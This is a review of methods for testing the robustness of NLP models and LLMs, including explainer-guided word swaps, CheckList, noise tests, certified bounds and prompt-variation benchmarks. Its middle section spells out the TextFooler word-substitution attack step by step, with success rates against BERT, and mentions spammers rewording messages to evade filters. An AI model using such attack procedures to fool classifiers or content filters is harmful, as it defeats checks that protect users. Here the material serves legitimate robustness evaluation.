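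The measure may also be misleading. As written, the formula compares the position of the top word, so it could count a change when the same word stays on top but an earlier word disappears. Conversely, if deleting any one word leaves a confident model's output unchanged, all the scores are equal, and a program that breaks ties by choosing the leftmost word will look very stable. Zhang and colleagues note that a stable explanation can still be wrong. They also note that their generative models were far larger than BERT and RoBERTa, so they can't separate the effect of size from that of design.

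### Preferences for certain words and positions

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for preferences by training models on data with nothing to learn. In one dataset, each text was a random sequence of 20 full stops and commas with a random label. No position carries information about the label, so over many texts the top score should fall about equally often on each position.

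They trained ten copies each of BERT and the newer ModernBERT, and tried six explainers. The table shows how unevenly the top scores were spread over positions, from 0 (perfectly even) to 1. Every text in the second dataset contained the same set of distinct punctuation marks in random order.

| Explainer | BERT, full stops and commas | ModernBERT, full stops and commas | BERT, mixed punctuation | ModernBERT, mixed punctuation |
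|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

For ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the beginning of the sequences of full stops and commas. This preference almost disappeared on mixed punctuation. It therefore depends on more than the explainer, and Kamp and colleagues conclude that such preferences arise from the combination of explainer, model and random seed. They also found lexical bias, a preference for particular words or punctuation marks. ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on average in two of the three artificial datasets, but more lexical bias in all three.

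A model with nothing to learn still produces an output, and if that output happens to depend on the first word, an explainer that favours the first word is correct. But the explainers gave different results for the same models, so they can't all have been correct. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the explainer that differed most from the others was also the furthest from an even spread over positions. This is partly a matter of arithmetic, because if most explainers are fairly close to an even spread, the one furthest from it will also be the furthest from them. That limits the pattern's use for detecting a bad explainer.

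The preferences were weaker on a task the models had learned. Kamp and colleagues joined three sentences about causes and effects in every possible order, so that each sentence appeared equally often in each position. BERT's explanations slightly favoured the last sentence. The strong preferences on random data are therefore more of a concern for models that have learned little than for accurate classifiers.

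In a question-answering test, an explainer biased toward the beginning would make the tester replace words such as "what" and "how" too often. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency would not necessarily reveal this bias, since both were close to zero for every explainer on the random data. Counting how often the keyword falls at each position is an easier way to check for it.

### Telling a fragile explainer from a fragile model

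When a small edit changes the explanation, either the explainer is unreliable or the model has started to use different words, in which case a faithful explainer's scores should change. Atmakuri et al. and Burger et al. tried to rule out the second possibility by requiring the predicted label to stay the same, but a model can reach the same label in different ways. For example, if an edit weakens the effect of "superb", the model may rely more on "brilliant" and still classify the review as favourable.

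Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, use a stricter condition. They compare the explanation of an input x only with those of inputs x̃ that satisfy

|F(x) − F(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ρ

where F is the model's raw score for the predicted class before its conversion to a probability. The altered input must be close to the original, as in earlier tests, and must also receive a similar score. The explainer's instability is then the average distance between the two explanations:

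average of ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖

where g(x) is the list of importance scores. They tested this on digits, small photographs and chest X-rays, with an image generator that they trained separately for each original picture. For each dataset, they used one well-trained model and one that they had stopped training early. Older measures ranked the explainers differently for the two models. For example, one measure placed Integrated Gradients last for the good photograph classifier but fourth for the bad one. The new measure gave the same ranking for both, as it should if it describes the explainer and not the model.

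The condition is looser than it sounds, because Kiourti and colleagues deliberately chose a large δ. Their example images allow the raw score to change by up to 5. If the other classes' scores stay the same, a fall of 5 can reduce a probability from 99.9% to about 87%. Even a much lower limit would not guarantee that the model used the same evidence, since different evidence can produce the same score. The experiments covered only images, but a tester could apply the idea to text by comparing explanations only when the edit barely changes the model's probability.

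The size of the edit matters too. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) divides the change in the explanation by the change in the text's meaning. Changing "press the delete key" to "hit the delete key" barely changed the meaning but left the two explanations almost uncorrelated, giving a ratio of 30. Changing "press" to "newspaper" altered the explanation less and the meaning much more, giving a ratio of 1.1. The ratio helps identify explanations that change for no good reason, but it doesn't show whether the explainer or the model is responsible.

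### Why a failure counts for more than a clean result

Despite these problems, defenders of explanation-guided tests have a good argument that a poor explainer causes a test to miss failures but not to report false ones. If a model answers a question correctly and then gives a wrong answer after an edit that preserves the meaning, it has failed, however the tester chose the word to edit. The tester can verify this from the two questions and answers, without looking at the explanation.

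Suppose that 40% of a model's questions contain one fragile word, whose replacement with a synonym changes the answer. The expected failure rate is

failure rate = q × r

where q is the share of questions with a fragile word and r is the probability that the explainer picks it. If r is 75%, the test reports a failure rate of 30%. If the explainer is no better than chance on eight-word questions, r is 1/8 and the failure rate is 5%. The failures are equally real in both tests, but the second makes the same model look much more robust.

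Even finding no failures is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust. If 300 questions produce no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that q × r is below about 1%, where q is the share of questions with a fragile word and r is the chance of finding that word. If r is 80%, q is at most about 1.25%, but if r is 10%, q could be as high as 10%. Testers rarely know r. They could estimate it with a planted shortcut, but the estimate would probably be too high because planted shortcuts are easy to find.

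The same problem affects comparisons between models, because r can vary by model. If FastText has a lower failure rate than an LSTM in a test guided by LIME, FastText may be more robust, or LIME may be worse at finding its weak points, as Desai and colleagues' results suggest.

A test that exposes a failure doesn't establish its cause. If a model changes its answer when "citizens" replaces "people" in the question about Warsaw, it may have relied too heavily on "people", or "citizens" may have led it to use another sentence in the passage. Trying several synonyms would help distinguish between these causes.

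The explainer can also affect the number of false failures. A good explainer may produce more invalid edits than a bad one because it more often picks the words that determine the right answer. The tester therefore still needs a validity filter.

A test can miss overstability even when the explainer is perfectly faithful. The explainer would correctly give "Broncos" a low score, so a test that edits only the highest-scoring word would not reveal that DrQA ignored the team's name.

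### Checks a tester can run

If an explainer samples at random, as LIME does, the tester can rerun it with, say, five different random seeds. If the same word ranks first every time, sampling noise is not a serious concern. If the top rank alternates among two or three words, the tester can increase the number of samples or edit each of those words separately. Repeating occlusion on the same model is pointless if the model's output is deterministic, because the scores will be identical.

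To draw conclusions about a type of model rather than one copy, the tester should also retrain it with different seeds. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) compared 100 equivalent models that all had perfect test accuracy. Their explanations agreed almost completely on a simple task in which one word determined the answer, and slightly less after the researchers shuffled the words in the training texts. Harder tasks may have several ways to reach the right answer, and copies of a model may rely on different words.

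A second explainer is most informative if it works differently from the first, such as Integrated Gradients alongside LIME. If the two highlight different words, the tester can edit each word separately and see which edit changes the model's answer. If they agree, that is only weak evidence that they are right, especially with LIME and SHAP, which both rely on running the model on texts with words removed and may make the same mistakes.

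The tester should also edit the lowest-scoring words for comparison, as Chen and Besenk did. If these edits change the model's answer about as often as edits to the top-scoring words do, a clean result on the top-scoring words is almost no evidence that the model is robust.

Low-scoring words are good targets for edits that should change the answer. In the Super Bowl question, the tester could replace "Broncos" with "Panthers" and check whether the model switches to the Panthers' practice site.

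## How this compares with other robustness tests

A model that passes an explainer-guided test may still fail on misspellings, negation or several edits at once. Other tests target these weaknesses. Some search for a combination of word changes that makes the model fail. Others check a list of language skills, add everyday errors to the text, or try to prove that no edit from a given set can change the model's answer.

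### Search-based attacks

TextFooler replaces one word after another until the model changes its answer. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed it for models that reveal only their output probabilities. It works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the right label falls.
2. Rank the words by this score and drop very common ones such as "the".
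3. For the top word, collect up to 50 words with similar embeddings, using the vectors in which Mrkšić and colleagues had pushed antonyms apart. Keep those with the same part of speech.
4. Try each candidate in the text, and reject it if the embedding of the whole text changes too much.
5. If any candidate changes the prediction, choose the one that keeps the text closest to the original, and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that most reduces the probability of the right label, and move on to the next word.

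TextFooler already contains an explainer, because its first step is occlusion with one addition. If deleting a word changes the predicted label, the word's score also includes the rise in the new label's probability. For example, if deleting "superb" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises that of "negative" from 0.1 to 0.7, the word scores 0.6 under plain occlusion and 1.2 under TextFooler.

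TextFooler and the 2018 swap test have different purposes. The swap test changes one word, so a failure can be traced to that word. TextFooler may change a dozen words in a long review, and its main result is the model's accuracy after the attack. The table shows the results for BERT.

| Dataset | Average words per text | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Model calls per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
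| Short film reviews (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Long film reviews (IMDb) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News articles (AG) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

Jin and colleagues also ran a control in which they changed the same share of words and chose replacements in the same way, but picked the words to change at random. BERT's accuracy then fell only to 68.3% on short film reviews, 80.8% on news and 59.2% on entailment.

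This seems to conflict with the finding by Yoo and colleagues that random order often did almost as well as an explainer's order. But Yoo and colleagues let the attack continue through the whole text, whereas Jin and colleagues limited the random attack to the share of words that the ranked attack had needed. Together, the studies suggest that ranking mainly reduces how many words an attack has to change. Jin and colleagues' control may also exaggerate the benefit of ranking, because the random version may no longer have skipped words such as "the", which have few useful replacements.

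Jin and colleagues checked whether the attacks had changed the right answer by having people label 100 film reviews and 100 sentence pairs before and after successful attacks. The labels agreed for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the pairs. One invalid edit changed "a kid is running" to "a girl is running", which doesn't follow from a description of a running kid. Under the stricter rules that Morris and colleagues later imposed, TextFooler succeeded on only 10.6% of short film reviews, so the accuracies in the table greatly overstate how often a careful rewording would cause BERT to make a mistake.

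Edits that fool one model often fail on another. Jin and colleagues took IMDb reviews that had fooled one of three models and gave them to the other two, which still classified 75% to 90% of them correctly. On entailment, the models classified 49% to 68% correctly. Testers therefore have to run the search again for each new model, which may pass a stored collection of successful attacks because those attacks target another model's weak points.

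The open-source toolkit *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) made such searches easier to repeat. It builds every attack from four interchangeable parts. The swap test fits the same scheme, so it is easy to compare with TextFooler.

| Part | TextFooler | 2018 synonym test |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Change the predicted label | Change the answer |
| Constraints | Similar word, same part of speech, similar text | Human check of the edited question |
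| Source of replacements | Word embeddings | WordNet and ELMo |
| Search | Continue down the ranking until the label changes | Replace only LIME's top word |

Eight of the 16 published attacks in the toolkit rank words by importance, including the one Feng and colleagues used to shorten questions to a word or two. Ranking words by their effect on the model is therefore a standard part of search-based attacks, even when researchers don't call it an explanation.

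Repeating an attack with new code can still give a different result. On short film reviews, TextFooler's success rate against BERT was 88.7% in the toolkit and 86.7% in the original paper. On news, it was 79.5% in the toolkit and 86.7% in the paper. For BAE, which takes its replacements from BERT, the rate on short film reviews was 61.5% in the toolkit and 48.3% in the original paper. A difference of a few points between two published attacks may therefore come from the code or the copy of the model. Some searches that don't rank words are also slow. Morris and colleagues tested them on only 100 IMDb reviews because 1,000 would have taken more than four days.

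A model can score better against an attack but become less accurate on unaltered text. When Morris and colleagues trained an LSTM on examples that TextFooler had altered, its accuracy under that attack rose from 2.2% to 29.6%, but its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 77.3% to 61.9%. If TextFooler fails against a model, the tester knows only that this particular search, with these replacement words, didn't find a successful attack.

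### Behavioural test suites

A search can only change texts that the tester already has, and those texts may rarely contain a double negative or a sentence about two people with different jobs. CheckList starts from a list of language skills and helps the tester write examples of each. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, arranged it as a grid. The rows are skills such as negation, synonyms, names, word order and the order of events. The columns are three types of test:

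- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers, such as "The food is not poor", which a model should not call negative.
- An invariance test makes an edit that should leave the prediction unchanged, such as replacing one place name with another in a tweet about an airline.
- A directional expectation test makes an edit that should move the prediction a certain way. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make it more positive.

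The tester writes templates instead of single sentences. The template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" gives 125 sentences if each gap has five possible phrases, including "I didn't love the food". A language model suggests words for the gaps, and the tester sorts them.

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with BERT and RoBERTa models trained on film reviews. The table shows the percentage of test cases each system failed.

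| Test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error | "thanks" → "thakns" | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Different place | "Cuba" → "Canada" | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Added insult | "You are lame." | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Negated criticism | "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

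BERT and RoBERTa had similar accuracy on ordinary film reviews, at 92.7% and 94.8%, but RoBERTa handled negation at the end of a sentence far better. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the ordinary reviews that contained a negation. Most of those reviews probably contain other clues to the reviewer's opinion, which the templates remove.

The tests also exposed overstability in question answering. A large BERT model scored 93.2% F1 on SQuAD, above the human score. Given the passage "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor." and the question "Who is not an actor?", it answered "Mark", and it failed every other question of this form. As with "Broncos" in the Super Bowl question, a swap test that edits only the top word would probably leave "not" unchanged. A tester who works through a list of skills will test negation regardless of which words the model relies on.

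A model can fail 100% of a test's cases and still be right on most other inputs, because the template repeats one construction that the model can't handle, with different names. The failure rate also depends on which templates the tester chooses, so its average over a whole suite would be a poor estimate of how often users will meet an error. A pass shows only that the model handles the sentences tested. The commercial services all passed simple fairness tests, treating sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the services are fair.

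The method also helped people who already tested their models carefully. In a session of about five hours, the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service thought of roughly 30 tests and ran about 20. The team found many bugs it had not known about, although its own benchmarks already covered negation.

In a more controlled study, 18 people with NLP experience spent two hours testing a BERT model for detecting duplicate questions. Six worked unaided, six received the list of skills, and six received both the list and the template tools.

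| Per person | Unaided | List of skills | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases in each test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Bugs worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list of skills seems to account for most of the benefit. The templates multiplied the number of cases by 40 but added only 0.7 bugs, a small difference for groups of six. The participants themselves judged which bugs were worth investigating, but a person who had written no tests later gave almost the same ratings.

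*Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's edits to large language models. The metamorphic tests that Cho and colleagues ran in the same year also suit these models and don't require known answers. Violations occurred in 18% of tests, but many were false alarms, so a violation is only a reason to look at the two texts.

### Noise and corruption tests

Most users make typing errors, even though they aren't trying to confuse the model. A noise test adds random errors to texts and measures how much accuracy remains. It needs no search or explainer, and the right answer is rarely in doubt, because people can still read "What is the primary lnaguage in Iceland?"

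Rychalska's group took this approach a year after the swap test, in *Models in the Wild* (2019). The paper introduces WildNLP, a program that simulates keyboard errors, misspellings and other common damage to text, and compares models on question answering, entailment, sentiment analysis and named entity recognition. The group found that high accuracy did not guarantee robustness, although newer text representations that take a word's context into account helped. It also tested whether training models on some kinds of damage made them more robust to others. The paper opens with nearly the same complaint as the 2018 paper, that NLP lacks a unified approach to robustness testing.

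Moradi and Samwald (2021) give detailed results for a similar test in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*. They tested four models on five tasks, using 14 kinds of damage to the input text. One task was to sort questions into 50 types by the kind of answer they call for. The table shows the scores of RoBERTa and the older ELMo, which builds its word vectors from individual letters.

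| Change to the question | RoBERTa | ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| Extra letter | 79.2 | 80.4 |
| Two letters swapped | 76.7 | 75.6 |
| Common misspellings | 60.5 | 61.9 |
| Synonyms from WordNet | 73.2 | 75.1 |
| Words in a different order | 78.5 | 62.9 |
| Different verb tense | 89.4 | 81.2 |

RoBERTa led by more than eight points on clean questions, but the two models scored about the same on questions with spelling errors. With only 500 test questions, ELMo's narrow lead on some rows could be due to chance, but chance could not explain the disappearance of RoBERTa's lead. Processing words letter by letter seems to have helped ELMo with misspellings, though it did much worse than RoBERTa when the word order changed. A company that handles typed customer messages could learn more from these figures than from the clean scores.

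The synonym result is less reliable than the spelling results. Edits to whole words may change a text's meaning, so Moradi and Samwald recommend checking them and, where necessary, correcting the label or dropping the text. They also used only 200 edited texts per task for synonyms, deletions and negations.

Noise tests also give very different figures for seemingly the same error. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped two letters in tweets, BERT failed 5.2% of the time. In Moradi and Samwald's sentiment test, swapped letters lowered BERT's accuracy from 92.2% to 78.3%. The texts differed, and Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the prediction changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. A noise result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the type of text, the number of errors in each text and the rule for counting failures.

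A good score on a test with random errors means that the model usually copes with that kind of error. It is weak evidence of how the model performs in the worst case, because a random error will rarely change the one word an answer depends on. Testers can use an explainer to target that word, as Atmakuri and colleagues did when they misspelled the word the explainer scored highest.

### Mathematical guarantees

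None of the tests so far can show that a model will withstand every permitted edit, because there are too many to try. Suppose a text has ten words and each has five acceptable substitutes. Each position then has six options, including the original word, so there are 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 versions. Testing them all at 1,000 per second would take about 17 hours. For a 20-word text, it would take more than 100,000 years.

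One way around this is to follow ranges of numbers through the network instead of separate texts. Jia, Liang and two colleagues applied these interval bounds to word substitutions in 2019. Suppose the substitutes for one word give a number a in its vector a value between 0.6 and 0.9, and the substitutes for another word give b a value between 0.1 and 0.4. If the network computes 2a − b, the result must lie between

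2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8 and 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7

The program repeats this for every calculation up to the output. If the right label has the highest score even in the worst case, no combination of substitutes can change the prediction. The program shows this without running the model on any edited text.

The ranges are often wider than they need to be. If a network adds a number *a* and later subtracts it, the result is always zero, but a program that treats the two steps as unrelated gives a range from −0.3 to 0.3. Such errors build up from layer to layer. A proof is still conclusive, but a failed proof may mean either that the model is fragile or that the ranges were too wide.

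Randomised smoothing, which the 2020 method SAFER applied to synonyms, avoids calculations inside the network. It makes many copies of a text, replaces words in each copy with random synonyms, and takes a majority vote of the model's predictions. If someone changes a word to one of its synonyms, the copies draw from the new word's synonyms, most of which may be the same as before. Suppose the synonym sets are equally large and the old and new sets for changed word i share a fraction oᵢ of their members. If the winning label has a share p of the votes, it must still win after R changes as long as

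p − (1 − o₁ × o₂ × … × o_R) > 1/2

With 95% of the votes and an overlap of 90% for each word, the left-hand side is 0.54 after five changes and 0.48 after six. The majority vote is therefore guaranteed to stay the same after any five changes, but not after six. The tester estimates p from a sample, so a small chance of error remains. The guarantee covers only the majority vote, not the model's answer to a single text. The method works with a model of any size, but testing 500 questions with 1,000 copies of each would require 500,000 model calls.

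### Explanations that come with a guarantee

La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, combined a proof with an explanation. They look for the smallest set of words E that fixes the prediction whatever happens to the remaining words within certain limits. For a network M and a text with vectors x, the condition is

M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ in B_E(x)

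B_E(x) contains every version of x in which the words in E keep their vectors and each other word's vector lies anywhere in the smallest box that encloses that word's k nearest neighbours. In one of the two algorithms, a program proposes a set of words, and a verifier either proves the condition or returns a counterexample.

For the review "a slow but moving film", the program might start with E empty, and the verifier might find that changing "slow" and "moving" reverses the prediction. E must then contain at least one of those words, so the program tries "slow". If the verifier now finds a counterexample that changes "moving" and "film", E must also contain at least one of those. The word "moving" satisfies both requirements. If the verifier proves that no change to the other words can affect the prediction, "moving" is the guaranteed explanation.

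An importance score does not prove that a prediction will stay the same when other words change. La Malfa and colleagues compared their method with Anchors, an explainer from 2018 that looks for words that nearly always keep the prediction the same while the other words vary at random. For simple networks trained on short film reviews, the prediction stayed the same in 99.6% of random variations on average, but only 12.5% of the Anchors explanations passed the verifier's exhaustive check. For convolutional networks, the figures were 99.5% and 0%. Random variation can miss rare failures that an exhaustive check finds, though some of those failures may involve vectors that match no real word.

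An overstable model can also meet the guarantee, because the box around a word may include the word's opposite. La Malfa and colleagues reduced this risk by training the word vectors on the sentiment task, which tends to move favourable words away from unfavourable ones. For questions about facts, where changing "1939" to "1945" changes the correct answer, the tester would have to choose the permitted substitutes by hand.

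The same verifier can test one word at a time. La Malfa and colleagues used it to check whether names such as "Salma Hayek" could affect a model's verdict on a film. For some reviews, no guaranteed explanation existed without the names, so some permitted change to the names alone would reverse the prediction. Instead of trying one synonym for the keyword in a swap test, a tester could check whether any vector in the keyword's box changes the answer.

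These proofs are hard to obtain for large models. La Malfa and colleagues used small fully connected and convolutional networks, with accuracies of 70% to 89%, and texts of up to 100 words. The standard version of BERT from 2018 is far more complex, with 110 million parameters. In the worst case, one of their algorithms takes exponentially longer as texts grow. Allowing slightly larger changes can also make the explanation useless. When each word's vector could move by 0.1 in any direction, the smallest guaranteed explanation for the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" was the entire review. Since verification and interval bounds both require the network's weights, an outside tester can't apply either to a model behind an API.

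### Choosing a test

The table compares the methods by what they require and what a tester can conclude if they find nothing wrong.

| Test | Access needed | Human work | Cost | Faults it finds best | What a clean result proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer-guided swap | Probabilities or gradients | Check the edits | About ten to thousands of runs per text | Heavy reliance on one word | The chosen edits to the chosen words did no harm |
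| TextFooler | Probabilities | Check the successful edits | 60 to 4,400 runs per text with BERT | Weakness to several substitutions at once | This search found no failure |
| CheckList | Answers | Several hours to write tests | One or two runs per case | Missing skills, such as negation | The model handles these examples |
| Metamorphic tests | Answers | Choose relations and check violations | Two runs per pair | Inconsistent answers | The outputs fitted the relation, though both may be wrong |
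| Noise tests | Answers | Little for typing errors, more for changed words | One run per damaged text | Weakness to everyday errors | Accuracy holds up under this kind of damage |
| Interval bounds, guaranteed explanations | Network weights | Define the permitted changes | Low for intervals, very high for explanations | Predictions that a permitted change could reverse | No permitted change alters this prediction |
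| Randomised smoothing | Answers | List the synonyms | Hundreds or thousands of runs per text | Predictions with a narrow majority | No permitted change alters the majority vote, with high confidence |

CheckList is a sensible place to start for a product about to go into use, because it covers basic skills and the team can rerun the tests on every new version. If users type their own text, adding a noise test takes little extra work. Both need only the model's answers, so they also work for models behind an API. Metamorphic tests suit the same models when the team has plenty of text but few known answers.

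Spammers will keep rewording a message until it gets through a filter. A search-based attack imitates them better than a test that changes a single word, and its designers have good reason to count every success, even when the wording is odd. Guarantees of robustness are worth the effort for a small classifier with a short list of permitted substitutes, especially if one wrong decision would do serious harm.

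An explainer-guided test is most useful when a team has a model that does well and wants to know what it relies on. For example, the news classifier changed its answer when "(AFP)" was removed. Nobody would have thought to put news agencies on a list of language skills, and a random typing error would rarely have changed those three letters. TextFooler could have found the same word, since it also ranks words by deleting them, but testers usually report accuracy after the attack, which would not have revealed the word. A tester who runs TextFooler can get much of the benefit of both methods by saving the ranking and noting which words the attack changed.

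## Whether an agreed procedure exists now

Researchers still have no agreed procedure for testing how robust a text model is, although they now share software and collections of altered texts. Kumar and Mishra's survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) found "no unified metrics or benchmarks". Another survey, *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), made uniform benchmarks a goal for the next two years. Rychalska and colleagues made much the same complaint in 2018 about far simpler models.

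### How the 2025 surveys define and measure robustness

Under Kumar and Mishra's broad definition, a robust model stays accurate, factual, safe and fair when its inputs, its context or the kind of data changes. Zhang and colleagues focus on prompts, the texts users give a model, and require accurate and relevant responses however a user phrases the question. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models*, limit robustness to natural variation and deliberate attacks, and treat fairness separately. So if a hostile prompt makes a model favour one group of people, Kumar and Mishra would call that a robustness failure, while Yuan and colleagues could call it a fairness failure.

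Zhang and colleagues also give a formula. In simplified form, a robust model keeps this sum low even for the most damaging permitted edit:

L(X, Y) + α L(X′, Y′) + β d

L is the model's loss, X and Y are the original text and its correct answer, X′ and Y′ are the edited text and its correct answer, and d is the distance between the model's outputs on the two texts. Y′ may differ from Y, so the formula also covers edits that should change the answer, which the 2018 synonym test left out. But each researcher chooses α, β and the permitted edits, so two groups can follow the formula and get results that can't be compared.

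The surveys also recommend different tests. Kumar and Mishra's table has more than 20 benchmarks, and Zhang and colleagues' tables have about 30 datasets and benchmarks. Only PromptBench and UMWP appear in both lists. PromptBench alters the characters, words and sentences of a prompt, and UMWP tests whether a model makes up answers to maths problems that have none.

Even measures of the same thing can disagree. Suppose a tester asks a question in ten wordings, and the model answers "Paris" nine times and "Lyon" once. Three published measures of consistency would give these scores:

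| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | Share of responses that give the most common answer | 0.9 |
| Consistency rate | Share of all pairs of responses that agree (36 of 45) | 0.8 |
| Output consistency | 1 if all responses agree, otherwise 0 | 0 |

Researchers keep adding new measures. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes several just for changes in wording, including PromptSensiScore. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) proposes two more and rates both "high" for sensitivity to changes in robustness, though these ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements.

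Explainers hardly appear among the evaluation methods. None of the roughly 20 metrics in Kumar and Mishra's table uses an explainer, and interpretability is last in their list of eight directions for future work. Zhang and colleagues list "explainable evaluation" as a goal for the next five years. Yuan and colleagues discuss explanations in a separate section, mainly on how well explanations match human reasoning.

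Some attacks still look for important words, however. Yuan and colleagues include TextFooler and HotFlip, and HotFlip uses gradients to choose which words to change. Zhang and colleagues describe a method that extracts the words a model relies on and compares predictions across several datasets to separate genuine clues from spurious ones. This resembles the 2018 use of LIME, but they discuss it under hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up facts.

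### From swapped words to varied prompts

Besides the question, a prompt for a large language model often contains an instruction, a few solved examples and a list of possible answers. Testers can vary all of these, and they usually apply the same kinds of change to every prompt instead of looking for the word that matters most.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested models this way:

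1. They took existing benchmarks, including MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).
2. They made four kinds of edit. They introduced typing errors and other damage to words, padded the prompt with characters such as spaces or quotation marks, added context such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the question.
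3. They checked whether each edit kept the right answer and the information needed to find it. A language model judged 100 examples for every combination of benchmark and edit, and three experts also labelled 35 examples for each of the riskiest combinations.
4. They ran the models on the original and edited prompts and compared the scores.

The judges found that 99.8% of the edits kept all the crucial information, so invalid edits can explain very little of a loss of several points. The table shows the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each kind of edit, Romanou and colleagues used the variant that lowered accuracy the most on each benchmark.

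| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3, 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that the largest commercial models are sensitive in much the same way as smaller ones. Their results for damaged words support this, since every model lost six to ten points. But padding hurt the 8B models far more than the commercial ones, and Llama's average loss halved between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimum reasoning, so it might have done better with more. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* describes another study that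 found larger models more robust to rewording, while Kumar and Mishra report no consistent link between size and robustness.

Paraphrasing reduced accuracy only slightly, except for GPT-5. Models may now handle rewording well, but Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may also have made the questions easier by rewriting them in standard language. These losses are not comparable with the 2018 failure rates, which covered only questions that a model had first answered correctly. A change in overall accuracy can hide new errors if the model also correctly answers questions it previously got wrong.

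To measure such changes, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of a model's results (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The first part is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard. The second is large when a model answers the same question correctly in one version and incorrectly in another. Their brittleness score is the second part divided by the total, and it reached about one half for some models. They ran each prompt only once, so the score can also include random variation in a model's responses.

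The score is hard to compare between models of different accuracy. Suppose two models each answer ten of 100 questions correctly in half of the versions. Model A always gets the other 90 right, while model B always gets 40 right and 50 wrong. The variance within questions is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 for both. The total variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for A and 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475 for B. Dividing the variance within questions by the total gives brittleness scores of 53% for A and 10% for B. The more accurate model looks five times as brittle, although both are unstable on the same number of questions.

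In Brittlebench, a single kind of edit changed the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. According to a later study, however, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing often lowered scores but left rankings stable. The two findings are compatible, because paraphrases were the mildest edits in Brittlebench and a ranking changes whenever two nearly equal models trade places.

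The way a test marks answers can also make models look fragile. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and traced much of the variation in scores to rigid marking, which rejected correct answers if they were worded unexpectedly. When a language model marked the answers instead, scores varied much less. An agreed procedure would therefore have to specify how to mark the answers as well as how to edit the prompts.

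### Whether robustness comes with accuracy

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that a model becomes robust on a task once it has mastered that task, so researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately. Rychalska and colleagues (2018), by contrast, argued that researchers should test robustness separately from accuracy.

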